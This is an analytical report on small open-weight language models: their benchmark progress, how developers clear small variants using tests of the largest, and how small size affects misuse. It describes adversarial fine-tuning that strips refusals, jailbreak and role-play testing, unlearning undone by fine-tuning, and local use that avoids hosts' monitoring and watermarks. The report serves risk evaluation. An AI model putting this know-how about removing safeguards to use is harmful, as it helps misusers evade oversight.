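
The most basic objection is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI finished GPT-3 before MMLU existed, so GPT-3 could not have learned from the exam. By the time Meta trained Llama 3.2, copies of the questions had been online for years. Some of the five-point difference between the two models could come from contamination.

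AIME 2026 largely avoids this problem. It is a mathematics contest with new questions each year, and the 2026 questions did not exist when Google collected the data for Gemma 4's main training, which runs only up to January 2025. E2B still scored 37.5% against Gemma 3's 20.8%. Google could have used newer material in later training, and the contest has only 30 questions, but contamination is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large, and the thinking mode is a much better one.

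Tuning to a benchmark is harder to rule out. A developer can keep the benchmark's questions out of the training data and still train heavily on similar ones, which raises the score more than general usefulness. Epoch warns that small open models are especially likely to have been trained this way, so they may actually lag the frontier by more than 6 to 12 months.

Private tests, whose questions outsiders can't see, provide some evidence that public test scores overstate open models' abilities. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Those figures cover open models of all sizes, and some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly. But if the same bias affects small models, and there is no reason to think it doesn't, public scores make them look several months more advanced than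 they are.

Small models also remain poor at remembering obscure facts. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no improvement in this at a given size across 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that result, though they found serious faults elsewhere in the paper.

The conclusion that a small open model overtook GPT-2 holds despite all of these objections. Llama 3.2 1B scores 17 points higher on a test where GPT-2 barely beat guessing, even though the difference in settings favored GPT-2.

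Small open models have also clearly overtaken GPT-3, but the size at which they did so is less certain. Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-3 by about 25 points on MMLU, far more than contamination is likely to explain. The 1.2-billion-parameter model's five-point lead is less convincing. It is reasonable to conclude that a model with 8 billion parameters can match GPT-3 on academic questions, and that one with about a billion probably comes close, except on tasks that depend on recalling rare facts.

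The 2024 result is only a tie with GPT-3.5, and a little benchmark tuning could have produced it. The 2026 models provide much stronger evidence. Gemma 4 E4B leads by more than six points on the multilingual version of the exam, and Qwen3.5-9B scores 82.5 on a harder exam. An open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters can therefore match GPT-3.5 on academic questions, though the evidence does not cover everything people used GPT-3.5 for.

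Gemma 4 E2B outperforms Gemma 3 27B in mathematics and programming when it can reason before answering, but it still trails in general knowledge. Google's statement that the smaller model "roughly matches" the larger one is fair as an average, but an average is of little use for judging a release, because someone who wants help writing code gets a better model in a much smaller file.

Qwen3.5-9B's lead over gpt-oss-120b is the least certain. It is less than two points on each of two public tests, and an independent tester has confirmed the developer's figures only on a different test. A private test of both models would settle the question better than more public scores. The result matters to a release decision even if the 9-billion-parameter model isn't ahead. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for catastrophic risks before publishing it, and there is a reasonable case for doing the same with a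 model that scores within a few points of it at a thirteenth of the size.

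## Clearing small variants on tests of the largest model

A developer that releases a model in several sizes can run its most serious safety tests on the largest and apply the result to the others. Meta did this with Llama 3.2, OpenAI with gpt-oss, and Google adopted it as a general rule for Gemma 3. The practice replaces a loose presumption that small models are low-risk with an argument whose premises someone can check.

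### The upper bound

Take a single danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. Let h(N) be the hazard of a variant with N parameters, meaning how much it can help with that task. Let N_max be the size of the largest variant, and T the threshold at which the developer considers a model too dangerous to release. The argument has two premises:

h(N) ≤ h(N_max) for every smaller variant

h(N_max) < T

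If both are true, every smaller variant is also below the threshold.

Developers set these thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls them critical capability levels and defines each as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

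Tests of the largest variant can clear the smaller ones only if the largest is below the threshold. If it is above, a smaller variant may be above or below, and the developer has to test it to find out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology. If OpenAI had made a small open model from the same system, its tests of ChatGPT agent could not have cleared the small model. Small variants also can't be cleared this way if nobody tested the largest. As developers' best models cross more of these thresholds, fewer small variants will qualify.

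The second premise is also harder to establish than it looks. To clear the smaller variants, a developer needs an upper bound on what the largest can do, but a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and someone more skilled might get more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests based on prompts alone can only give a lower bound on a model's worst behavior. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that its results on hacking challenges are probably lower bounds.

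A developer can deal with this by leaving a margin. Let m be the largest variant's measured score, e the most that better testing might add, and d the most by which a smaller variant might beat the largest. The clearance holds if

m + e + d < T

Suppose the threshold is 60 points, better testing could add 6 points to the largest variant's score, and a small variant could score 2 points higher than the largest. If the largest variant scores 50, the family is cleared, because the total is 58. A score of 55 is also below the threshold, but it doesn't clear the family, because the total is 63. So the family can still be cleared when the first premise is slightly false, as long as the largest variant scores well below the threshold.

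### How Meta cleared Llama 3.2

Meta had tested whether two older and larger models, the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, would help someone plan or carry out an attack with chemical or biological weapons. Meta wrote in the Llama 3.2 model card that it had "determined that such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models".

For cyberattacks, Meta relied on two studies of the 405-billion-parameter model. One examined whether the model made people better or faster at hacking, and the other tested whether it could carry out a ransomware attack autonomously. Meta wrote only that it "broadly" believed the testing carried over to the smaller models, and it did not explain why it was more confident about weapons.

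The card states the first premise, that the small models are less capable, but it gives no results for the large ones, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn whether the second premise is true. The heading of the weapons section includes radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the section describes only chemical and biological testing.

The first premise is very plausible in this case. The 405-billion-parameter model is about 330 times the size of the 1B model and 126 times the size of the 3B. The 3B model does about as well as or better than Llama 3.1 8B on a few tests. It scored 67.0 against the 8B model's 67.1 on calling software tools, tied with it at 32.8 on graduate-level science questions, and scored 19.0 against 17.2 on summarizing. These results would be a problem if Meta had based its clearance on the 8B model, but it based it on the 405B model, which is 50 times larger.

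Meta calls the small models derivatives of Llama 3.1, but it trained them on a new mix of public data. If the new mix included dangerous material that the older one lacked, a small model could provide dangerous information that the tested model could not. This is unlikely to matter much, because Meta distilled the small models partly from Llama 3.1 and models of their size retain few obscure facts. Even so, Meta could have checked by testing the small models with a short set of questions.

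Meta had been more cautious with the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, which it held back until it could finish red-teaming. The two decisions are compatible because red-teaming is largely a search for bad behavior, which the upper bound does not cover. For Llama 3.2, Meta repeated the safety training it had used for Llama 3 and told developers to check that their own systems were safe enough. It also recommended lighter safeguards for phones, such as a 1-billion-parameter filter.

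### What OpenAI tested in each size of gpt-oss

The OpenAI model card for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b gives results for both models on ordinary benchmarks and tests of everyday safety, but the tests against OpenAI's danger thresholds cover only the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Type of test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Reported | Reported |
| Refusals, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, false statements and bias | Reported | Reported |
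| Thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Below High in all three | Not reported |
| Adversarial fine-tuning for biology and cybersecurity | Below High in both | Not reported |

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI's paper on the adversarial fine-tuning, explains only that the work focuses on "the more capable gpt-oss-120b". The smaller model's clearance for catastrophic risks therefore depends on an assumption OpenAI does not state, that the larger model's risk is an upper bound on the smaller model's.

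The tests of the larger model were much more thorough than usual. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. It then trained one version to use a web browser and answer biology questions, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

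The biology version did well on written questions but poorly at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one set of 108 such problems, every model OpenAI tested scored below the median expert, who got 42%. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model remained below High.

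The hacking version was further below the High threshold. It came within three percentage points of OpenAI's closed o3 model on professional-level challenges, but o3 was well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also built five simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a complete attack, and no model succeeded on any of them without help.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. None of the recommendations described in the card was to run the same tests on gpt-oss-20b.

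### How far apart the two sizes are

OpenAI ran its general benchmarks on both models, and the results show that how far the smaller one falls behind depends heavily on the task. The scores below are percentages. Users can set how long the models reason, and these results are for the high setting unless noted.

| Test | What it measures | 120b | 20b | Lead of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
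| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 30.0 | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | Customer service with software tools | 67.8 | 54.8 | 13.0 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, without web access | 16.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.1 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, with tools | The same | 80.9 | 74.2 | 6.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 14.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
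| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same | 19.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 62.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | The same | 52.6 | 53.2 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 97.9 | 98.7 | −0.8 |

The larger model answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. OpenAI attributes such gaps to smaller models containing less knowledge of the world. On the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI ran, the larger model solved about eight more at high reasoning, but the smaller model was slightly ahead at medium reasoning.

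SWE-bench Verified is also one of the tests OpenAI uses for AI self-improvement, so this one threshold test has scores for both model sizes, and they are almost the same. Clearing the 20b model on the 120b model's results still works here because both were far from the threshold, but it means treating the two as about equally capable. The 20b model has less than a fifth of the parameters, yet its size is hardly a reason to consider it safer. If the 120b model had been just above the threshold on this kind of task, the 20b model might well have been too.

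Biology probably depends more on knowledge, so the smaller model should be further behind there. But tools seem to make up for some of the missing knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger model's lead fell from 4.0 points to 1.7 when both models had tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. On programming contests, access to a terminal cut its lead from 233 rating points to 106. OpenAI tested the adversarial biology model with web browsing, which is the right basis for an upper bound on the smaller model's abilities. If OpenAI had tested the larger model without a browser, the smaller model could have beaten the result by using one.

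### Google's exception for Gemma 3

Google has stated the upper-bound argument more openly than OpenAI. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) adopts the heuristic that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". Google therefore ran a streamlined set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved detailed assessments of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. It had tested earlier Gemma models for capabilities relevant to extreme risks.

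Google then made an exception. Farabet and Warkentin (2025) explained in *Introducing Gemma 3* that the model's improvement in science and mathematics had led Google to test specifically whether people could misuse it to create harmful substances. They reported a low level of risk. The decision shows that Google did not treat the heuristic as proof and tested again when new models improved in a relevant subject.

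The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 55.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 89.0%. Even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 75.6%, although it trailed the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on general academic questions, with 43.6% against 56.9%. A developer therefore could not have used tests of its previous largest model to set an upper limit on the new small model's mathematical ability.

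The tests were fairly narrow. Google DeepMind used multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, plus a similar test on chemical hazards, and concluded that the Gemma 3 models had little knowledge in these areas. It published neither the scores nor which of the four sizes it had tested. Closed questions also mainly measure recall, the weakest area for small models. They would not detect a small model's ability to find and apply information it has not memorized, and the gpt-oss results suggest that a small model comes closest to a large one in this ability.

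Training data also differed within the family. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, the 12B on 12 trillion, the 4B on 4 trillion and the 1B on 2 trillion. The smaller models were trained on less text, which supports treating the largest model's results as an upper bound if the larger models' data included everything in the smaller models' data, but Google did not confirm this. The 12B scored slightly higher than the 27B (75.8 against 74.9) on FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stay true to a supplied document.

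### Current practice with Gemma 4

Google no longer mentions the heuristic for Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that the models undergo the same safety evaluations as Gemini and that, with safety filters off, they produced minimal policy violations "across all model sizes". The policies cover child abuse material, dangerous advice, sexual content, hate speech and harassment. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, makes the same statement about all five sizes together and gives no violation rate for any of them.

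This is better than inferring the small models' behavior from the largest one's, but it leaves out the most serious risks. Neither document gives results for weapons or cyberattacks, although the report cites Google's Frontier Safety Framework. For its closed flagship of November 2025, Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. If the "same" evaluations include tests for these risks, Google has run them on Gemma 4 and left the results out of its report.

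Google's reason for testing Gemma 3 applies even more strongly to Gemma 4. The 27-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose from 34.3% in Gemma 2 to 42.4% in Gemma 3. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scores 84.3%, though some of the increase comes from its thinking mode. Even the phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B slightly outscores Gemma 3 27B on this test, so it has reached the level at which Google decided to test the previous generation.

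Google could be relying on Gemini as the upper bound, since Gemma 4 uses research and technology from Gemini 3. That would work only if Gemini is below the danger thresholds with its safeguards removed. A finding that Gemini is acceptable behind Google's filters and account bans would not be enough.

Gemma 4's E2B, E4B and 12-billion-parameter models accept audio, but its two largest models don't. Tests of the largest, which has 31 billion parameters, therefore cannot show whether the smaller ones refuse harmful spoken requests. Google's statement about policy violations covers text and image inputs, but not audio.

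The middle sizes don't always rank in order either. On Terminal Bench Hard, a test of difficult command-line work, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 18, the 26-billion-parameter model 14, and the 31-billion-parameter model 36. The 26-billion-parameter model uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, so it has fewer active parameters than the 12-billion-parameter model. Testing the 31-billion-parameter model, the most capable variant, would still be a sound basis for clearing the smaller ones, but testing the 26-billion-parameter model would not be a sound basis for clearing the 12-billion-parameter one. Developers should choose which variant to test by its scores on relevant tasks, since ranking by total parameters can give the wrong order.

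### Behavior has to be measured at each size

The first premise often fails for faults of behavior, as opposed to dangerous skills. Studies that measured several sizes of one model family have found that some faults get worse as models shrink and others barely change.

False statements are the clearest example of a fault that gets worse in smaller models. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, and gpt-oss-20b 91.4%. On questions about people, the rates were 49.1% and 53.2%. Someone relying on the smaller model for medical or legal facts would be misled more often, so clearing it based on tests of the larger one would understate the risk.

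Results on refusals are less consistent. In OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), both gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini. In a harder test based on realistic conversations, the smaller model did worse than o4-mini on requests involving illegal or violent acts, though better than the older GPT-4o. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* found more risky behavior in the smaller gpt-oss model than in the larger one. A tester of Mistral's 2026 models found the 3-billion-parameter model about as easy to trick through role-play as the larger ones.

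Google DeepMind measured how often Gemma 3 models reproduce passages from their training data by giving each model 50 tokens of a training document and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models differed only marginally, while the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced less. The largest model's result is therefore a reasonable upper bound on this risk for the smaller models, but choosing the 4-billion-parameter model over the 27-billion-parameter one barely reduces the risk.

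OpenAI and Google both ran refusal tests on every model size but did not report threshold tests for every size. This division is sensible because refusal tests are mostly automatic and easy to repeat, and there is little reason to expect a larger model's results to apply to a smaller one.

### Fine-tuning after release

A clearance for open weights has to cover the versions that other people make, so the comparison should be between the most dangerous versions someone could make from each model. Tests of the large model as released do not measure either version. Fine-tuning a small model on a narrow task can make it better at that task than a larger general-purpose model, and anyone can remove refusals from a model of either size.

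OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b comes closest to meeting this condition, because it estimated how dangerous the largest model could be made. The test then clears gpt-oss-20b as long as the smaller model would not surpass the larger one after both had the best available fine-tuning. This is likely to hold for biology, where the smaller model starts far behind on knowledge, but it is less certain for programming and related skills, where the two start nearly level. OpenAI found that further training on hacking challenges added little to the larger model, which already had extensive training in using tools, but it did not report trying the same on the smaller one.

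The Llama 3.2 card describes no adversarial fine-tuning for models of any size. The 1B and 3B models are so much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter model that this omission probably doesn't matter for them. It would matter for a family whose largest variant is only a few times bigger than the next.

Developers have few technical ways to prevent such changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that Google released Gemma 3 27B and Meta released Llama 4 Maverick without safeguards designed to resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed dozens of such defenses but tested them against different attacks and with different metrics, so their results are hard to compare. It also argues that open models are probably approaching critical capability levels, since they are only months behind closed ones,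 and that tampering could make this worse.

If the largest open variants do cross those levels, testing them will no longer show that the smaller ones stay below, just when developers most need to know whether they do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* warns that if progress continues at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" could reach High.

### How often developers meet the conditions

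The best survey of the field is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organization RAND in May 2026. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers designed most existing tests for closed models and that these tests miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches, labeled PE1 to PE4, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

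RAND's summary of the review does not list the four approaches or specify whether any of them requires testing each size, so the result can't show how many developers clear small variants on tests of a larger one. But it does suggest that most model families lack a well-tested largest model, which is needed to set an upper bound for the smaller ones.

The main argument for testing only the largest variant is that it saves money and effort. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are difficult to evaluate at scale because there are thousands of them, their designs vary, and new ones appear continually. Tests that involve fine-tuning are especially demanding because each one requires its own training run. Studies with human volunteers or outside experts are also expensive, and repeating them for a 1-billion-parameter model would usually be a poor use of the participants' time.

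That argument is much weaker for automated tests, because small models are the cheapest to run. OpenAI had already prepared the questions and grading for gpt-oss-120b, which needs a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory. The 20b model runs in 16 GB, so OpenAI could have run the same automated biology and hacking tests on it at relatively little extra cost, and measured its abilities instead of assuming them. Some developers do test each size separately, as Inkling-Small's developer did for that model and its larger sibling.

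## How small size changes what a misuser can do

Developers' pre-release tests estimate how much a model could help someone do harm, but not how many people could get that help. A less capable model can pose a greater risk than a more capable one if far more people can use it.

### Expected misuse as a product

One way to weigh reach against ability is to multiply four terms:

expected misuse = N × s × p × H

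N is the number of people able to use the model, s is the share of them who try to misuse it, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm when one does. (The result includes harm that people would otherwise have done with another tool, so it can be much larger than the marginal risk.)

Small size raises N because more people own hardware that can run the model. It usually lowers p, since weaker models make more mistakes, and it may lower H if those mistakes limit people to smaller crimes. It could raise or lower s. Someone with a private copy is less likely to get caught, which encourages misuse, but a poor tool attracts fewer people. People who can use a model only because it is cheap may also be less determined than those who would have paid for a better one.

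A small model therefore causes more expected harm only if its advantage in reach is greater than its combined disadvantage on the other three terms. The table shows two worked examples with invented figures.

| | Simple fraud, large model | Simple fraud, small model | 20-step attack, large model | 20-step attack, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to use it (N) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
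| Share who try (s) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 5% | 12.2% | 0.00366% |
| Harm per success (H) | $5,000 | $3,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm | $150,000 | $300,000 | $12.2 million | $73,000 |

In the fraud case, the small model's expected harm is twice the larger model's. The small model has 100 times as many potential users, and the other three terms, though all lower, together reduce the harm only 50-fold.

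The attack has 20 steps, and all of them must work. The large model gets each step right 90% of the time and the small one 60%, so their chances of finishing are 12.2% (0.9²⁰) and 0.00366% (0.6²⁰). The large model is one and a half times as reliable on a single step but more than 3,000 times as likely to complete the attack, so the small model can't make up the difference with a hundredfold advantage in reach.

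A skilled person can narrow this gap by correcting the model's mistakes, so the result also depends on the user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Small size mainly reduces the infrastructure and money an attacker needs. The attacker still needs the other four, and may need more skill and knowledge than with a large model, which could supply some of both.

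Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A careful analyst would calculate the product for each group and add the results. Well-resourced groups could already run a large model, so releasing a small one mostly adds people from the less skilled groups, who are the least likely to succeed at anything difficult.

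### What small size makes easier

Someone who wants to run a very large open model usually has to rent chips or buy access from a hosting company, which may keep records and can close the account. A small model can run on cheap hardware, so no other company may be involved. A hosting company can also add a watermark or other label to the output, which helps websites recognize machine-made text and images. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can leave such labels out.

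Small models also take less computation to fine-tune. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about a fiftieth as much as a 405-billion-parameter model for the same data. This helps anyone who wants to adapt a model to a particular harmful purpose. The saving matters less for removing refusals, because one person can do that and share the modified model.

Developers can't rely on more thorough safety training to prevent this. Some have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the effect, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

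A misuser can also make up for a small model's lower quality by sending more messages, because the model is cheap to run. If each message independently has a chance q of fooling someone, the chance that at least one of n messages works is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.3% for a large model and 0.1% for a small one, the large model has a 59% chance of at least one success with 300 messages, and the small one has a 63% chance with 1,000. This approach works for spam and common kinds of fraud, where the sender loses almost nothing when a message fails. It works much less well against a target that notices repeated failures and responds.

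Finally, developers can build a small model into other software at little cost, and misusers can then use it through products they didn't make. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few open base models, a flaw in one base model spreads to all the products built on it. The original developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Someone who gets around one product's refusals may therefore be able to use the same trick on others for a long time.

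### Puri's simulation of past campaigns

Puri took four kinds of real abuse and estimated how much computing power a misuser would need to produce similar material with models under 30 billion parameters.

| Historical case | Material in the simulation | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, with losses of more than $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails and two images | 15 to 30 days |
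| Automated Twitter accounts around Britain's vote to leave the European Union, with about 65,000 posts | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Phone fraud with cloned voices | One spoken reply in a live conversation | 1 to 2 seconds |
| DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude images of real people | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

Puri ran several open models on a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each task took. The text models were Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. He then repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, numbers of messages and model sizes. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims. He also divided the lower estimates by ten in case attackers used more efficient software.

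One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the resulting range of estimates. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri wrote that such a system would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

By a rough calculation, the Twitter campaign needs little computing power. At Puri's upper limits, it consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Spread over 15 days, that is about eight tokens a second, which a small model can generate on one good home computer.

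The simulation assumes that models under 30 billion parameters write, speak and draw well enough for the campaigns to work. Puri acknowledges that this is "not totally proven" but expects such models to be good enough soon, if they aren't already, because they are improving quickly. His simulation is good evidence that N is large, but it does not measure p or H.

Two of the historical cases also suggest that writing was not the hardest part. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Twitter campaign took place before language models could have written convincing messages. The Twitter campaign used 13,000 accounts, which a language model does not supply. For the email fraud, Puri assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts. A small model would make such campaigns cheaper, but someone without the accounts still could not run them.

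### How well small models persuade and deceive

The evidence for Puri's assumption is strongest for short persuasive messages. He cites a 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. The paper's title describes "diminishing returns" from increasing size. The Cornell survey of GPT-2 found a similar leveling off, at much smaller model sizes, in how credible readers considered news stories.

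If larger models are barely more persuasive, p is nearly the same for a small model and a large one, and the comparison depends on reach, which is wider for the small model. But the experiment tested single messages. A fraudster who has to answer a suspicious victim's questions for a week needs a model that stays consistent and remembers details, and small models may do much worse at that. A successful political message may also do little damage. The stories the Cornell researchers generated hardly changed readers' views on policy.

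Even much smaller models can produce convincing fake images and voices. In an experiment that Puri cites, people identified fake faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator with fewer than 1 billion parameters, about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another, people recognized synthetic speech only about 60% of the time. The recordings came from small open models such as MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters. That is less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-2, so a parameter limit based on language models would be useless for judging whether a voice generator could help a fraudster.

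Puri's evidence on targeted phishing is less direct. Studies found that Claude 3.5, a closed model, wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those by human experts, and was better than paid human persuaders at changing people's beliefs and behavior. Several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in user votes on Arena, which Puri treats as a sign that small models can now be as persuasive. That is plausible, but Arena users vote on answers to a wide range of ordinary questions, and a model can win those votes without being equally good at deceiving a particular person.

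### Size and refusals in a simulated hospital

Refusals matter most when misusers can't fine-tune them away, as when they give instructions to a product that someone else built and controls.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each prompt described the room, listed 11 things the robot could do, and gave one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or write commands for the robot. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the researchers checked 45 of its judgments by hand.

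The models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of responses on average, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. Among the 46 open-weight models, larger ones tended to have lower violation rates. The Spearman correlation between size and violation rate was −0.357 (p = 0.015), where −1 would mean that violation rates always fell as size increased and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Squaring −0.357 gives about 0.13, so size accounts for only 13% or so of the variation in the models' ranking by violation rate.

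Release date predicted violation rates somewhat better than size did, with a correlation of −0.463 among open models. Because newer models also tend to differ in size from older ones, Nakao and Takemoto estimated the two effects together for 45 models. Violation rates were about 10 percentage points lower for a model one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, and 13 points lower for one a standard deviation newer. A recent small model can therefore be safer than an older large one. All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, including those with 70 billion parameters.

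Closed models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open models. Size alone can't explain this gap, since one of the open models, DeepSeek V3.2, has 685 billion parameters, and an old closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction into a harmless version to check whether the safer models were refusing everything, and found that most were not. Llama 3.2 3B was the only model that refused more than half of the harmless instructions (57%), yet it followed most of the harmful ones.

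A prompt reminding the 17 models with the worst records to behave responsibly lowered their average violation rate only slightly, from 90.1% to 84.6%, and Gemma 3 1B's rate rose by 3.3 points. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B, a medical model, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Anyone who builds a product on a small model has to test such a prompt on that exact model.

These results go against the idea that small models are safer, at least when users don't modify them. But the test counted what a model agreed to do and assumed the robot would carry out valid commands correctly. It did not measure whether smaller models would be less competent at a complicated harmful task.

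### Where large models keep the advantage

People who modify a model to remove its safeguards gain less when the model is small, because it has weaker abilities to expose. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards grows with scale.

Small models also make more mistakes than large ones, and the gap is large on some tasks relevant to serious misuse. On difficult command-line work, for example, Gemma 4 E2B fell far behind the largest model in its family. An attacker who relies on the smaller model for a long technical task faces much the same problem as the small model's user in the 20-step example.

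People also don't need to own hardware with enough memory to run a large model, because they can pay to use one on someone else's computers. Puri notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, while the comparable GPT-4.1 costs $8. At that price, the 10 million tokens for the simulated Twitter campaign would cost about $80, far less than ten secondhand V100s.

Hosted access therefore gives large models much of the same reach as small ones, and for many people N is hardly smaller. The small model's remaining advantage to a misuser is privacy. OpenAI can cut off a customer who uses GPT-4.1 to run a disinformation campaign, as it did with state-backed hackers, but only if it notices. Puri argues that these closures make offline models more attractive to attackers. But someone who can easily open new accounts, or who buys access from a careless host, has less reason to accept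 a weaker model for the sake of privacy.

### Model sizes in incident reports

Investigators could test these arguments by recording which models people misuse, but so far they have published little that helps. Puri wrote in January 2026 that reports of AI-assisted attacks rarely disclose the model. He mentions that the security company SlashNext measured a 1,265% increase in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, but the figure doesn't distinguish small models from large ones or show how much of the increase AI caused.

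The clearest evidence of harm from models that need little hardware concerns images. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They did not break this down by model size, but Puri ran Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, on a single V100 GPU. People downloaded DeepNude, a variant of another lightweight model, more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies were still circulating years after its developer's version was no longer available.

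For language models, the most detailed recent evidence comes from cyberattacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 2026) described attackers' use of Artex, a tool that turns a goal in ordinary language into commands for breaking into computer systems. Its developer said it was for authorized security testing, but attackers have used it since at least August, including against South Korean financial institutions, from which they took personal information about some 67,000 people. According to the alert, as quoted in Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026), the tool helps people with "minimal technical expertise".

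Artex relies entirely on outside providers' language models, including closed ones such as Claude and GPT and open ones such as Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators analyzed, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of capability and relatively low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing.

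The alert does not give the models' sizes, and a name like "Flash" does not reliably indicate size. But the attackers' preference suggests that they weigh cost and refusals as well as capability, so the model they misuse need not be the best available. Their use of outside providers also suggests that many of them bought access instead of running the weights themselves, in which case small size gave them no hardware advantage.

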